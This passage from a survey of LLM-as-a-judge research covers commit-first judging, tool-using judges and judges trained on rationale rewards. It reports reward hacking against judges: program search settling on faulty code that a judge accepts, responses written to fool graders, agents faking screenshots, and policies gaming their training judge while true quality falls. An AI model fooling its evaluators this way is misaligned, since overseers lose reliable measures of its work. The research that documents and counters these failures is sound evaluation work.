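Even a judge with the right material may follow an answer's reasoning once it has read it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge scores how plausible the answer looks, not whether it is correct. Zhou proposes hiding the answer until the judge has seen the question and committed to its own solution. The judge then accepts the answer only if it matches that solution.

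Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this commit-first judging. Gozel reports Zhou's finding that a judge that worked through the problem with the answer in view still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, and that committing first reduced this to 1.2%. Gozel also examined 24 relevant default configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None had the judge commit first, and nine asked it to solve the problem step by step with the answer in view.

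Gozel then tested how well the method works when a search selects answers the judge will accept. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs in 12 rounds of eight. After each round, the search kept the two highest-scoring programs as the starting point for the next. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then showed which programs were correct. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

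| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Commit-first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Read a length of time from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the responsible line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. A quotation check would have approved this evidence, and the verdict followed from it, but the judge had misunderstood the task. When the judge had to record its solution first, that solution was correct, and it passed no faulty programs.

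In the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, so commit-first judging rewarded programs that did the same. By the end of one run, the programs passed an average of 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution. The judge still gave them an average score of 0.99. In the other run, the average pass rate recovered to 95.8%.

In commit-first judging, the verdict is only as reliable as the judge's own solution. The judges in Zou and colleagues' study had the same problem when they wrote their own reference answers. The problem is worse when a search uses the judge to select answers, because the search keeps whatever passes and can settle on an answer that the judge wrongly accepted.

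Gozel suggests having the judge solve a task several times beforehand and running the hidden tests on its solutions. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the time task in none. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times. When Haiku was the ordinary judge on that task, only 4 of the run's 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, so a larger model isn't always the safer choice.

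Three attempts give only a rough estimate of how often Opus 4.8 solves the interval task. If the true rate were one in three, the model would have had a one-in-nine chance of committing to a correct solution in both runs. It may have been lucky, or the estimate may be too low.

The study is also very small. It covers four short programming tasks, and two of them were uninformative because Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start. Both judges are Claude models, and the main comparisons have two runs each. None of the four tasks met the rule Gozel had set in advance for choosing them.

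The method also needs tasks where two answers can be compared. A judge could write its own advertisements for Tips, but a good response wouldn't have to match them. Checking the judge's solutions requires trusted tests, which a developer could use to grade the responses directly. The advance check therefore saves work only if success on a few tested tasks predicts success on similar ones, but Gozel's two judges differed even from one small program to the next.

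## When should a judge run checks itself, and what does that cost?

One of Elasky and colleagues' judges traced the same input through a program twice and got two different results. Running the program would have settled the question. A judge with tools can run code, open files or operate an application, then base its verdict on what it finds. It still has to choose useful checks and act on the results, and every check takes time and costs money.

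### What counts as a judge that acts

You and colleagues call this approach Agent-as-a-Judge. By their definition, the judge must carry out at least one explicit check and use its result. The check can gather new evidence, verify a particular point, or reassess a judgment in the light of another check's findings. They describe the process as a loop:

1. The judge starts in a state *s*₀, which contains the work and any context.
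2. At each step *t*, it chooses an action *aₜ* based on its current state *sₜ*, such as opening a file.
3. The action returns an observation *oₜ*, such as the file's contents, and the judge adds this to its state.
4. When the loop stops at step *T*, the judge derives its verdict from the final state: ŷ = *g*(*s_T*).

Unlike in basic judging, the verdict can therefore draw on the observations as well as on the work and its context.

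The definition excludes asking five models for an overall score and taking a vote. It also excludes giving models different job titles when they all repeat the same scoring task. Later steps have to use the results, so a plan or rubric that no later check uses doesn't qualify either. A fixed sequence of tests can qualify, so the judge doesn't have to choose its own checks.

Meeting the definition doesn't make a judge accurate. You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Brown et al.'s Claude judges also had tools, and some found the right answer but then gave the opposite verdict to match a hint.

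### Sending criteria to a program

The simplest approach is to decide in advance which checks to run. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for questions about images. In their system, RLR³, the rubric marks each criterion as checkable by a program or needing a judge.

Suppose the question is what time a clock shows, and the correct answer is 3:45. A language model extracts the time from the response, and a program compares it with 3:45. The model never sees the correct time, so it can't copy that instead. If no program can decide a criterion, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference text, the model judges it and awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

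Yu and colleagues don't allow a rubric to present a model's judgment as a value for a program to check. For example, a model could report "true" for "the response correctly says that the man in the red hat is left of the bicycle", but a program that looked for the word "true" would only repeat the model's judgment.

The grader's test set contained 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately defective ones, with 250 for each of four kinds of defect. The table shows how often each version of the grader wrongly gave credit.

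| Defect | RLR³ | Without the program | With the image visible | With nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 18.7% | 22.4% |

The program lowered the rate of wrong credit by 0.4 to 3.6 points. On the ordinary responses, all four versions were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference. The model did slightly worse when it was shown the image. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model worked out the answer itself and then credited the response with it.

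The final comparison is exact, but it depends on a model to extract the right value. On responses written to fool the grader, RLR³ wrongly gave credit on 21.4% of the criteria that a program checked and 13.7% of those that the model judged. The two groups contain different criteria, so programs aren't necessarily easier to fool, but a response can clearly get undeserved credit by misleading the extractor.

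### Letting the judge write the program

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) let the judge choose which checks to run. Their system, ReVeR, uses two models with 4 billion parameters each. Liu and Wang have the first model write the criteria from the task alone because criteria based on comparing responses can overlook a requirement that every response meets or every response misses.

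The second model judges one response at a time and can run Python. If a criterion depends on something computable, such as a word count, the judge should write a short program and base its verdict on the output. Each criterion is either a hard rule, which scores 0 or 1, or a principle, which scores from 0 to 100. The total is:

S = hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

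The second term is always below 1, so principles matter only when two responses meet the same number of hard rules.

In one example, a user wanted a college recommendation containing the letter p at least 15 times. Response A had 16 and response B had 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program. A met three of the four hard rules and scored 10 on the only principle, so its total was 3 + 10/101 = 3.10, while B's was 2.00. The judge preferred A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, an 8-billion-parameter judge that only reads the responses, had the same letter rule but preferred B all six times. In one run, it wrote that only B satisfied the rule.

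The table compares ReVeR with the best judge without tools on each set of response pairs.

| Pairs | ReVeR | Best judge without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from IFEval | 83.3% | 70.8% |
| Instructions from IFBench | 75.9% | 65.9% |
| RewardBench 2, instruction following | 55.0% | 41.9% |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 72.9% | 79.9% |
| RewardBench, chat | 85.4% | 95.3% |
| Average over all 11 sets | 69.1% | 66.3% |

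ReVeR's advantage is largest on tasks with explicit instructions, which often involve something a program can count. Judges with 32 billion parameters did better than ReVeR on reasoning and chat. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Python, because the judges also differ in size, training and rubrics. But TIR-Judge, another trained judge that runs code, scored 83.0% on the IFEval pairs, which suggests that running Python helps there.

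Giving a judge access to a tool isn't enough, though. The model that ReVeR started from, with the same interpreter and instructions but no special training, averaged only 57.0%. Programs can also fail to run properly. In Liu and Wang's training examples, 29.1% of them crashed or ran out of time, so ReVeR gives its judge up to three attempts per response. And Python can't look up whether a college has open enrolment, which was part of another hard rule in the example.

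### Inspecting the live environment

Sometimes the decisive evidence isn't in the response at all. An agent's last screenshots may not show whether it saved a file or changed a setting. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a judge for this situation (they are a different group from the one that measured rationale consistency). It works as follows:

1. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved.
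2. If every check is satisfied, it rules the task a success. If any check is violated, it rules it a failure.
3. Otherwise, it sends the unresolved checks to a second model, the probe. The probe operates the application in the state the agent left it and looks for evidence, under instructions not to change anything.
4. The judge updates its checks with the probe's findings. It can send the probe out a second time if some are still unresolved.

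In one task, every slide of a presentation needed notes. GPT-5.4, as judge, had the probe do a slide-by-slide comparison, and the probe kept scrolling without settling the question. VeriCUA's judge had the probe look for a slide without notes, since one such slide was enough to prove failure.

The judge learned from the following rewards:

| Verdict | Without a probe | With a probe |
|---|---|---|
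| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Still unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when a check is worth making. Suppose the judge always reaches a verdict, and is right with probability *p* if it stops now and *q* if it probes first. The expected rewards are:

- stop: *p* − 0.7(1 − *p*) = 1.7*p* − 0.7
- probe: 0.7*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.3

Probing therefore raises the judge's expected reward when *q* > 1.7*p* − 0.4. The rewards discourage some useful checks, because even a probe that always led to the right verdict would raise the expected reward only when *p* is below 0.82. They also encourage some useless checks. A probe that doesn't improve accuracy (*q* = *p*) still raises the expected reward when *p* is below 0.57, because the penalty for a wrong verdict is smaller after a probe.

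Wang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with automatic tests of whether the agent had succeeded. They trained the judge only on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, without a probe | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| Untrained 4B model, with a probe | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with two examples, with a probe | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
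| VeriCUA, 4B, with a probe | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

The closest comparison with a judge without tools is the trained judge with its probe disabled. Wang and colleagues measured its agreement on OSWorld at 74.1% without the probe and 82.0% with two rounds of probing. The gap may overstate the benefit, because without the probe the judge has to leave some checks unresolved. An unresolved verdict always counts as a disagreement with the test, even though a forced guess would sometimes have been right.

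GPT-5.4 did almost as well as VeriCUA on OSWorld, but the probe processed more than twice as much text when GPT-5.4 directed it. The evidence that training beats a larger model comes mainly from the phone tasks in MobileWorld. On the web tasks, training added only 1.3 points over 100 runs, which could easily be chance.

The trained judge also seems to stop too soon. When Wang and colleagues used it to supply rewards for training an agent, it called the probe about 4% of the time, yet 18.6% of its verdicts disagreed with the automatic tests. It must therefore have made most of its mistakes without probing. When it does probe, it may pass on the probe's errors, because it is instructed to accept the probe's findings unless a screenshot clearly contradicts them.

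### No credit without evidence

A judge needs a rule for claims it can't verify. ReVeR counts a hard rule as unmet when the evidence is insufficient. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to 114 long computer tasks, such as finding a fault on a monitoring dashboard, correcting a configuration file and supplying screenshots of the result.

Their judge is GPT-5.5 with tools to open files, view images and run commands. It splits each item the agent must deliver into three to eight clauses, such as "the trace list contains at least 100 items", and cites evidence for its verdict on each. A clause that the judge can't verify for itself earns nothing, which Li and colleagues call "fail-by-default". The item's score is:

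*c* = (clauses satisfied + ½ × clauses partly satisfied) / all clauses

If three of the five clauses are satisfied, one is partly satisfied and one is unverified, *c* = 3.5/5 = 0.70. If the unverified clause is mandatory, *c* can't exceed 0.40. A run needs a final score of at least 0.8 to pass. The run scores zero if the judge can quote strong evidence of cheating from the agent's record, such as code that draws a fake screenshot.

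A judge that saw only the finished files passed 53.5% of GPT-5.5's runs, while the full judge, which also read the agent's record and searched it for cheating, passed 33.3%. Across the four GPT models compared, the full judge's pass rate was 10.3 to 20.2 points lower. This difference combines the effects of both extra steps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the no-credit rule. A lower pass rate also doesn't prove that the full judge is more accurate, although people did spot-check its verdicts.

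Under this rule, a judge that checks nothing has to fail everything. When the verdict is used as a reward, failing everything is safer than passing everything. But the rule also penalises good work whenever the judge can't open a file or looks in the wrong place.

### Paying for reasoning

A judge without tools can still put in more effort by reasoning before it answers. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested this on three small Qwen 3 models that can reason first or answer at once. The table gives results for the largest model (4 billion parameters) on three of the four parts of RewardBench. The last column gives the average computation over all four parts, relative to answering at once.

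| Method | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0× |
| With a rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3× |
| With a reference answer from a stronger model | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4× |
| With seven worked examples | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2× |
| Several answers combined | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0× |
| Reason first | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8× |

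Reasoning was the best use of extra computation except on safety, where the judge needed the policy that a rubric supplied. Combining several quick answers took more computation than reasoning and barely helped. Reasoning also made the judge harder to sway with padding. When Jayarao and colleagues made the worse response wordier, the judge's verdicts were 83.5% consistent when it reasoned and 73.9% when it didn't.

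Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 46.6% on hard chat, which is worse than guessing. Reasoning may also raise the price by more than it raises computation, because providers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Reasoning also can't reveal a setting that isn't in the prompt.

### Escalating from a cheap judge to a costly one

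Many verdicts are easy, so paying for reasoning or tools every time may be wasteful. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a cheaper arrangement built on JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible verdict, with no written reasons. The procedure is:

1. JEV judges every item. Its confidence, *q*, is the highest probability it assigns to any verdict.
2. If *q* reaches a chosen threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
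3. Otherwise, a stronger language model judges the item, and its decision is final.

The average cost per item is the cheap judge's fee plus the share of items escalated times the strong judge's fee. For example, if the strong judge costs 250 times as much as the cheap one and the system escalates 20% of items, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 250 = 51 times the cheap judge's fee, or about a fifth of the cost of using the strong judge every time.

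The right threshold depends on how much a mistake costs. If the strong judge is right with probability *a* and charges *c*, and a wrong verdict costs *L*, escalation pays when (*a* − *q*)*L* > *c*, or:

*q* < *a* − *c*/*L*

With *a* = 0.95, a fee of 1 cent and a loss of 20 cents per mistake, the threshold is 0.90. A larger loss per mistake raises the threshold. The calculation works only if *q* is close to the true probability that the cheap judge is right.

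On average, JEV is more accurate when its confidence is higher. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which summarises the study, its accuracy rose from 47.7% when its confidence *q* was below 0.6 to 99.1% when *q* was 1.0. Checking for low confidence would also catch most verdicts that depend on the order of the responses. Reversing the order changed JEV's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and only three of those changes had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

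The savings are most attractive for ordinary preferences. On RewardBench, the *Guide* reports 92.2% accuracy for JEV and 86.7% for GPT-6, though it attributes part of JEV's lead to mislabelled examples. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to tell whether a difficult answer is correct, JEV scored only 78.6%, and the *Guide* says escalation is warranted. Elaborate wrong answers misled JEV, and its confidence wasn't a reliable sign of these mistakes.

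A likely reason is that a judge's confidence falls when the signs in a response conflict. A polished but wrong derivation may show no conflict until someone works through it, so a judge that hasn't done so can be wrong but confident. The system then accepts the verdict without sending the item to the stronger judge. The only remedy is to give *q* less weight in the decision, since a better second judge can't correct items it doesn't receive.

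Escalation can also fail when *q* is low, if the stronger judge is missing the same evidence as the cheap one. In Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak's experiments, using a more expensive judge didn't make up for missing source documents.

It is therefore safer to choose how to check each item by the type of criterion before considering confidence. A program should count the characters in a slogan and a probe should look for the saved file, even if the cheap judge is highly confident. A derivation should go to a judge that can work through it. Confidence can then determine which of the remaining items, such as a choice between two friendly replies, get a second opinion.

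## Can a judge be trained to check, and do models trained on its scores improve?

Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are right gives it no incentive to check the evidence when an easier method gets just as many right. The obvious remedy is to reward the judge for its reasons too, and four research groups published ways of doing this in 2026. They differ mainly in what they compare the reasons with. Two use a reference explanation, one uses a separate model's verdict on each criterion, and one uses the responses being judged.

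### Comparing the reasons with a reference

Wang and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency, turned the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into lists of reasons for training. The judge writes its own reasons in order of importance, then its verdict. Another model marks which of the judge's reasons match human ones. The rationale reward is the list's average precision:

R_rationale = Σₖ P@*k* × I(*k*) / (number of human reasons)

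I(*k*) is 1 if the judge's *k*-th reason matches a human reason and 0 if it doesn't. P@*k* is the share of the judge's first *k* reasons that match.

The experts gave four reasons for their choice of advertisement. If a judge lists five reasons and only the first three match the experts', its reward is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If only the last three match, its reward is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. The second reward is lower because the judge put two reasons the experts didn't give ahead of the three they did.

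The outcome reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and the judge's final reward is the product:

R_final = R_rationale × R_outcome

A right verdict with no matching reasons therefore earns nothing, and neither do good reasons followed by a wrong verdict.

The invented group of eight judgments shows the effect. Four judgments count the characters in the slogans, four go by appearances, and three of each four reach the right verdict. Suppose that the reasons in a correct judgment score 0.6 if the judge checked and 0 if it didn't. Three judgments then earn 0.6 and the other five earn nothing. The average is 0.225 and the standard deviation is 0.2905, so GRPO, which compares each judgment with the rest of its group, assigns these advantages:

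- checked and correct: (0.6 − 0.225)/0.2905 = 1.29
- all others: (0 − 0.225)/0.2905 = −0.77

With an outcome-only reward, all six correct judgments had an advantage of 0.58. Now training discourages the three that were correct by luck as strongly as the two wrong ones. Any positive score in place of 0.6 would produce the same advantages, as long as the unchecked judgments score 0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

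Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. This could raise benchmark scores, but the judge's verdict contradicted its reasons 16.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% when the rewards were multiplied. Rewarding only the reasons failed in a similar way, because the judge then got no reward for a correct verdict.

*R-Align*, by Lai and colleagues, uses an all-or-nothing version. The judge gets 1 if its verdict is right and a second model accepts its rationale, and 0 otherwise. The second model picks out the decisive points in a reference rationale and checks whether the judge's rationale includes them. In the example of the user who froze during a presentation, the reference rationale gives sympathy as the reason to choose response A, so a judge that picks A for its bulleted list gets 0.

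Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, as in Lai and colleagues' tests of existing judges, and it had human reviews to work from only for HelpSteer3. The judge therefore learns to match Gemini's explanations at least as much as human ones. Calling Gemini for every judgment in training would have cost too much, so gpt-oss-120B decided whether each rationale passed.

### Checking each criterion with a separate model

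Chen and colleagues designed STEP-GRM to stop a judge from picking a winner and then filling in its criteria to match. During training, a second model, called the probe, receives the task, both responses and just one of the judge's criteria. The probe gives its own verdict on that criterion without seeing the judge's other criteria, the judge's verdicts on them or the judge's overall choice.

If the judge writes *m* criteria, its criterion reward is:

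R_crit = (criteria on which the judge and the probe agree) / *m*

The total reward gives equal weight to the outcome and the criteria, plus a little for following the format:

R = R_outcome + R_crit + 0.2 × R_format

Suppose the judge's criteria for the advertisements are the product name, the character limit and the "in advance" idea, and it picks B on all three. The probe also favours B on the first two but favours A on the third. With full marks for format, the judge's reward is 1 + 2/3 + 0.2 = 1.87. A judge that picks B overall but A on the third criterion receives 2.2. Because the rewards are added together, a judge that picks the wrong overall winner can still receive 1.2 if its verdicts match the probe's on all three criteria.

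The probe is trained beforehand and then frozen. If it kept learning alongside the judge, the two might come to agree on wrong verdicts.

Chen and colleagues use a reference rubric during training to assess whether the criteria are worth asking about, which the probe doesn't do. The model evaluates its own text a second time with access to the rubric, and training favours the wording that the rubric makes more likely. Once trained, the judge doesn't need the rubric or the probe.

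This table shows the results on HelpSteer3 with parts of the method removed. Process consistency is about the judge's choice of criteria, and local accuracy is about its verdicts on those criteria.

| Training | Outcome accuracy | Process consistency | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
| Outcome-only | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| Without the probe | 75.56% | 32.47% | 56.45% |
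| Without the reference rubric | 76.15% | 28.76% | 63.37% |
| Full method | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |

The probe mainly affects verdicts on individual criteria. Removing it lowers local accuracy by 9.3 points but outcome accuracy by only 1.1. When the rubric was removed instead, the main effect was on the choice of criteria, and process consistency ended below its starting point even with the probe. This is possibly because the judge writes its own criteria, so it can get a higher reward by choosing ones on which the probe is easy to predict.

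The probe's training mattered more than its size. On RewardBench, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.3% with a trained probe of the same size, 83.7% with an untrained probe of that size, and 84.3% with an untrained probe eight times as large. The 83.7% was no better than the judge's score without a probe. The trained probe had learned from evaluations by a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, so some of the benefit may come from the larger model's knowledge, passed on through the probe, rather than from the probe's independence.

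### Scoring reasons without a reference

A rationale can differ from a reference and still be valid, or resemble one while resting on false claims. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, a different group from the one that tested judges of computer-use agents, therefore do without reference explanations. Their method, DECERT, breaks a rationale into separate claims and computes three scores between 0 and 1:

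- Soundness measures whether the claims are true of the responses and follow from one another. A conclusion counts as no more reliable than the weakest claim it rests on.
- Coverage measures how many of the important issues the sound claims address. A model lists up to six issues from the task and the responses, without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

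In the last score, every criterion the rationale leaves unsettled counts against the verdict. For general conversation, correctness and instruction following each have a weight of 0.30, completeness has 0.25 and clarity 0.15. If a judge picks B and has established only that B is better on the first two, the margin is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, because A might be better on the other two. DECERT rescales this to (1 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60. If the judge has established only that B follows the instructions better, the margin is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 and the score is 0.30.

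The overall quality of a rationale is the geometric mean:

Q = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

A zero on any of the three makes Q zero, so a judge can't compensate for invented evidence by covering every issue.

In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gives the right answer, 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and gets about five minutes. Two sampled judgments chose A. The first identified the conversion error and scored 0.98. The second called B's five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A largely for its presentation. This second judgment scored 0.23 for soundness, 0.50 for coverage and 1.00 for decision support, giving a Q of 0.49.

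Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments of each comparison and used Q to pick a better and a worse one. They trained the judge with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better text more likely relative to the worse one. When the eight included both right and wrong verdicts, a right one always ranked above a wrong one. When all eight were right, the team paired the best-justified judgment with the worst-justified, if their Q differed by more than 0.25. A judge trained with outcome-only GRPO learns nothing from a group like this, because every advantage is zero. About 3,000 of DECERT's 8,000 pairs came from these groups.

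The scoring misses some flaws and penalizes some harmless changes. When Sun and colleagues deliberately damaged 2,000 judgments, Q fell for 89.5% of those with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% of those with key points removed. It also fell for 16.5–20.5% of judgments when the only change was an added true statement. The lists of issues are weaker still. On 500 examples, GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the lists for training, found only 29% of the issues that human annotators had listed.

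### What the judges gained

All four groups trained an outcome-only judge for comparison. The table gives the share of right verdicts.

| Study and judge | Benchmark | Outcome-only | Reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 30B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, 4B | RewardBench | 83.5% | 85.3% |
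| | RM-Bench | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| | RewardBench 2 | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| | RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 8B | RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| | JudgeBench, both orders | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen 8B | RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| | JudgeBench, both orders | 48.3% | 52.0% |

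Every row shows a gain, though several are under a point. On a third benchmark, PPE, the accuracy of both of Lai and colleagues' judges changed by at most 0.1 points. The JudgeBench scores aren't comparable between studies, because Sun and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge is right whichever response comes first.

The largest gains are on JudgeBench, where a judge must decide which of two answers to a difficult question is correct. On its 42 coding pairs, Wang and colleagues' 30B judge got 40 right, compared with 32 for the outcome-only version. They conclude that rewarding reasons leads the judge to verify the code. The result fits that explanation, but a difference of eight pairs is limited evidence for it.

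The judges' reasons improved by more than their verdicts:

| Study | Measure | Outcome-only | Reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| | Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Chen and colleagues | Process consistency | 27.4% | 35.3% |
| | Local accuracy | 54.3% | 65.8% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B | Right verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 44.6% | 34.6% |
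| Lai and colleagues, 14B | Right verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 46.9% | 29.2% |

Part of each gap exists because outcome-only training made the judge worse, except with Lai and colleagues' 8B judge. Wang and colleagues' model scored 0.239 on creative writing before any training, so rewarding its reasons added only 0.014. The same reward added 0.121 on HelpSteer3, the source of its training data. The judge seems to have learned much more about what HelpSteer3's reviewers object to than about finding faults in general.

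Training brought the reasons given by DECERT's judges closer to human ones, even though the judges never trained on human explanations. The match, measured by average precision, rose from 0.206 before training to 0.262 afterwards. It reached only 0.221 when the pairs in which both verdicts were right were left out of training. Those pairs can't train the judge to prefer one response over the other, so they must have improved how it justifies its choice.

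Sun and colleagues also came closest to testing whether a judge's reasons depend on the content. They changed an important fact in one response from each of 1,000 pairs, then checked whether the judge's rationale reflected the change. DECERT raised the share of rationales in which the judge revised its assessment of the edited point from 64.5% to 88.9% for the Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for the Qwen judge. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen.

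### What happens to the policies

These gains help in training only if they carry over to the policy. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with about the same accuracy, RRM-32B and an untrained Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B more often gives unsound reasons for its correct verdicts. They used each judge's scores as the reward for training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B. Both policies' rewards kept rising, but the policy trained on Qwen3-14B's scores kept improving on other benchmarks, while the one trained on RRM-32B's scores collapsed.

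The two judges differ in more than their reasons, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause. Lai and colleagues' comparison of R-Align with outcome-only training is better controlled. They tested each policy on eight benchmarks. The table gives separate average scores for the five where a program can check the answer (two maths competitions, science questions, coding and following precise instructions) and the three where an AI judge grades it.

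| Judge that supplied the reward | Program-checked benchmarks | AI-graded benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 |

R-Align's judges produced better policies than the outcome-only judges in both columns. But all four policies got worse on the program-checked benchmarks, although those trained with R-Align lost less overall. Some loss is expected because the training prompts were general conversation rather than maths or code. The loss on precise instructions is harder to explain, since a judge that checks should be good at teaching a policy to follow them. The policy trained with the 8B R-Align judge fell from 32.0 to 26.9 on that benchmark, while the one trained with the 8B outcome-only judge scored 30.3.

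Lai and colleagues also report that a judge's share of verdicts that are both right and soundly justified predicts the average score of the policy trained with it much better than the judge's accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the correlations are 0.947 for that share and 0.366 for accuracy. Most of the difference is due to one judge, RRM-32B. For the other six judges whose policies they tested, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 and 0.81. Checking whether a judge's reasons are sound can therefore expose an accurate judge that is bad for training, but it is less useful for predicting which of several ordinary judges will train the best policy.

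Wang and colleagues measured their policies on Arena Hard v2, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Training with the outcome-only judge raised the policy's score on creative writing from 41.1% to 62.0%, and training with the judge rewarded for its reasons raised it to 69.1%. The uncertainty is about two points either way, so the gap between the two trained policies is probably real. On hard prompts, the policy scored 19.1% with the outcome-only judge and 21.2% with the other, which is too close to tell which judge worked better. They suggest that creative prompts often contain required elements or word limits, which a policy can ignore if the judge doesn't check.

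Training a model on STEP-GRM's choices improved it, but the results don't isolate the effect of how the judge was trained. Chen and colleagues used various judges to choose preferred responses, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each judge's choices with DPO. The model's average score on two benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 48.8 with the 8B version of STEP-GRM, 46.9 with the 4B version, and 47.1 with the best alternative judges. The researchers didn't train a model with an outcome-only version of the same judge, so the 8B version's advantage could come from its training data or base model.

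### When a policy learns to fool its judge

Most of these policy gains appear on benchmarks graded by AI judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, shows that such grading can fail badly.

The researchers treated gpt-oss-120B as the standard of correctness and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some by giving a number immediately and others by reasoning first. The small judges' scores then served as the reward for training policies, which gpt-oss-120B scored separately. In the table's agreement column, 100 means that the small judge's scores match gpt-oss-120B's exactly.

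| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120B | Policy's final score from the training judge | Policy's final score from gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Near the maximum | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Near the maximum | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | High | Low |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120B | 89.3 | Near the maximum | High |

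Policies trained on the non-reasoning judges at first got higher scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120B. Then their scores from gpt-oss-120B fell while the training judge kept rewarding them. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120B brought the training judge's scores closer to gpt-oss-120B's, but they didn't prevent the fall either. Agreement with gpt-oss-120B on a fixed set of responses was again a poor guide to how well a judge would work in training. A 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120B slightly less often (85.9) than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, but the policies trained on it kept their high scores.

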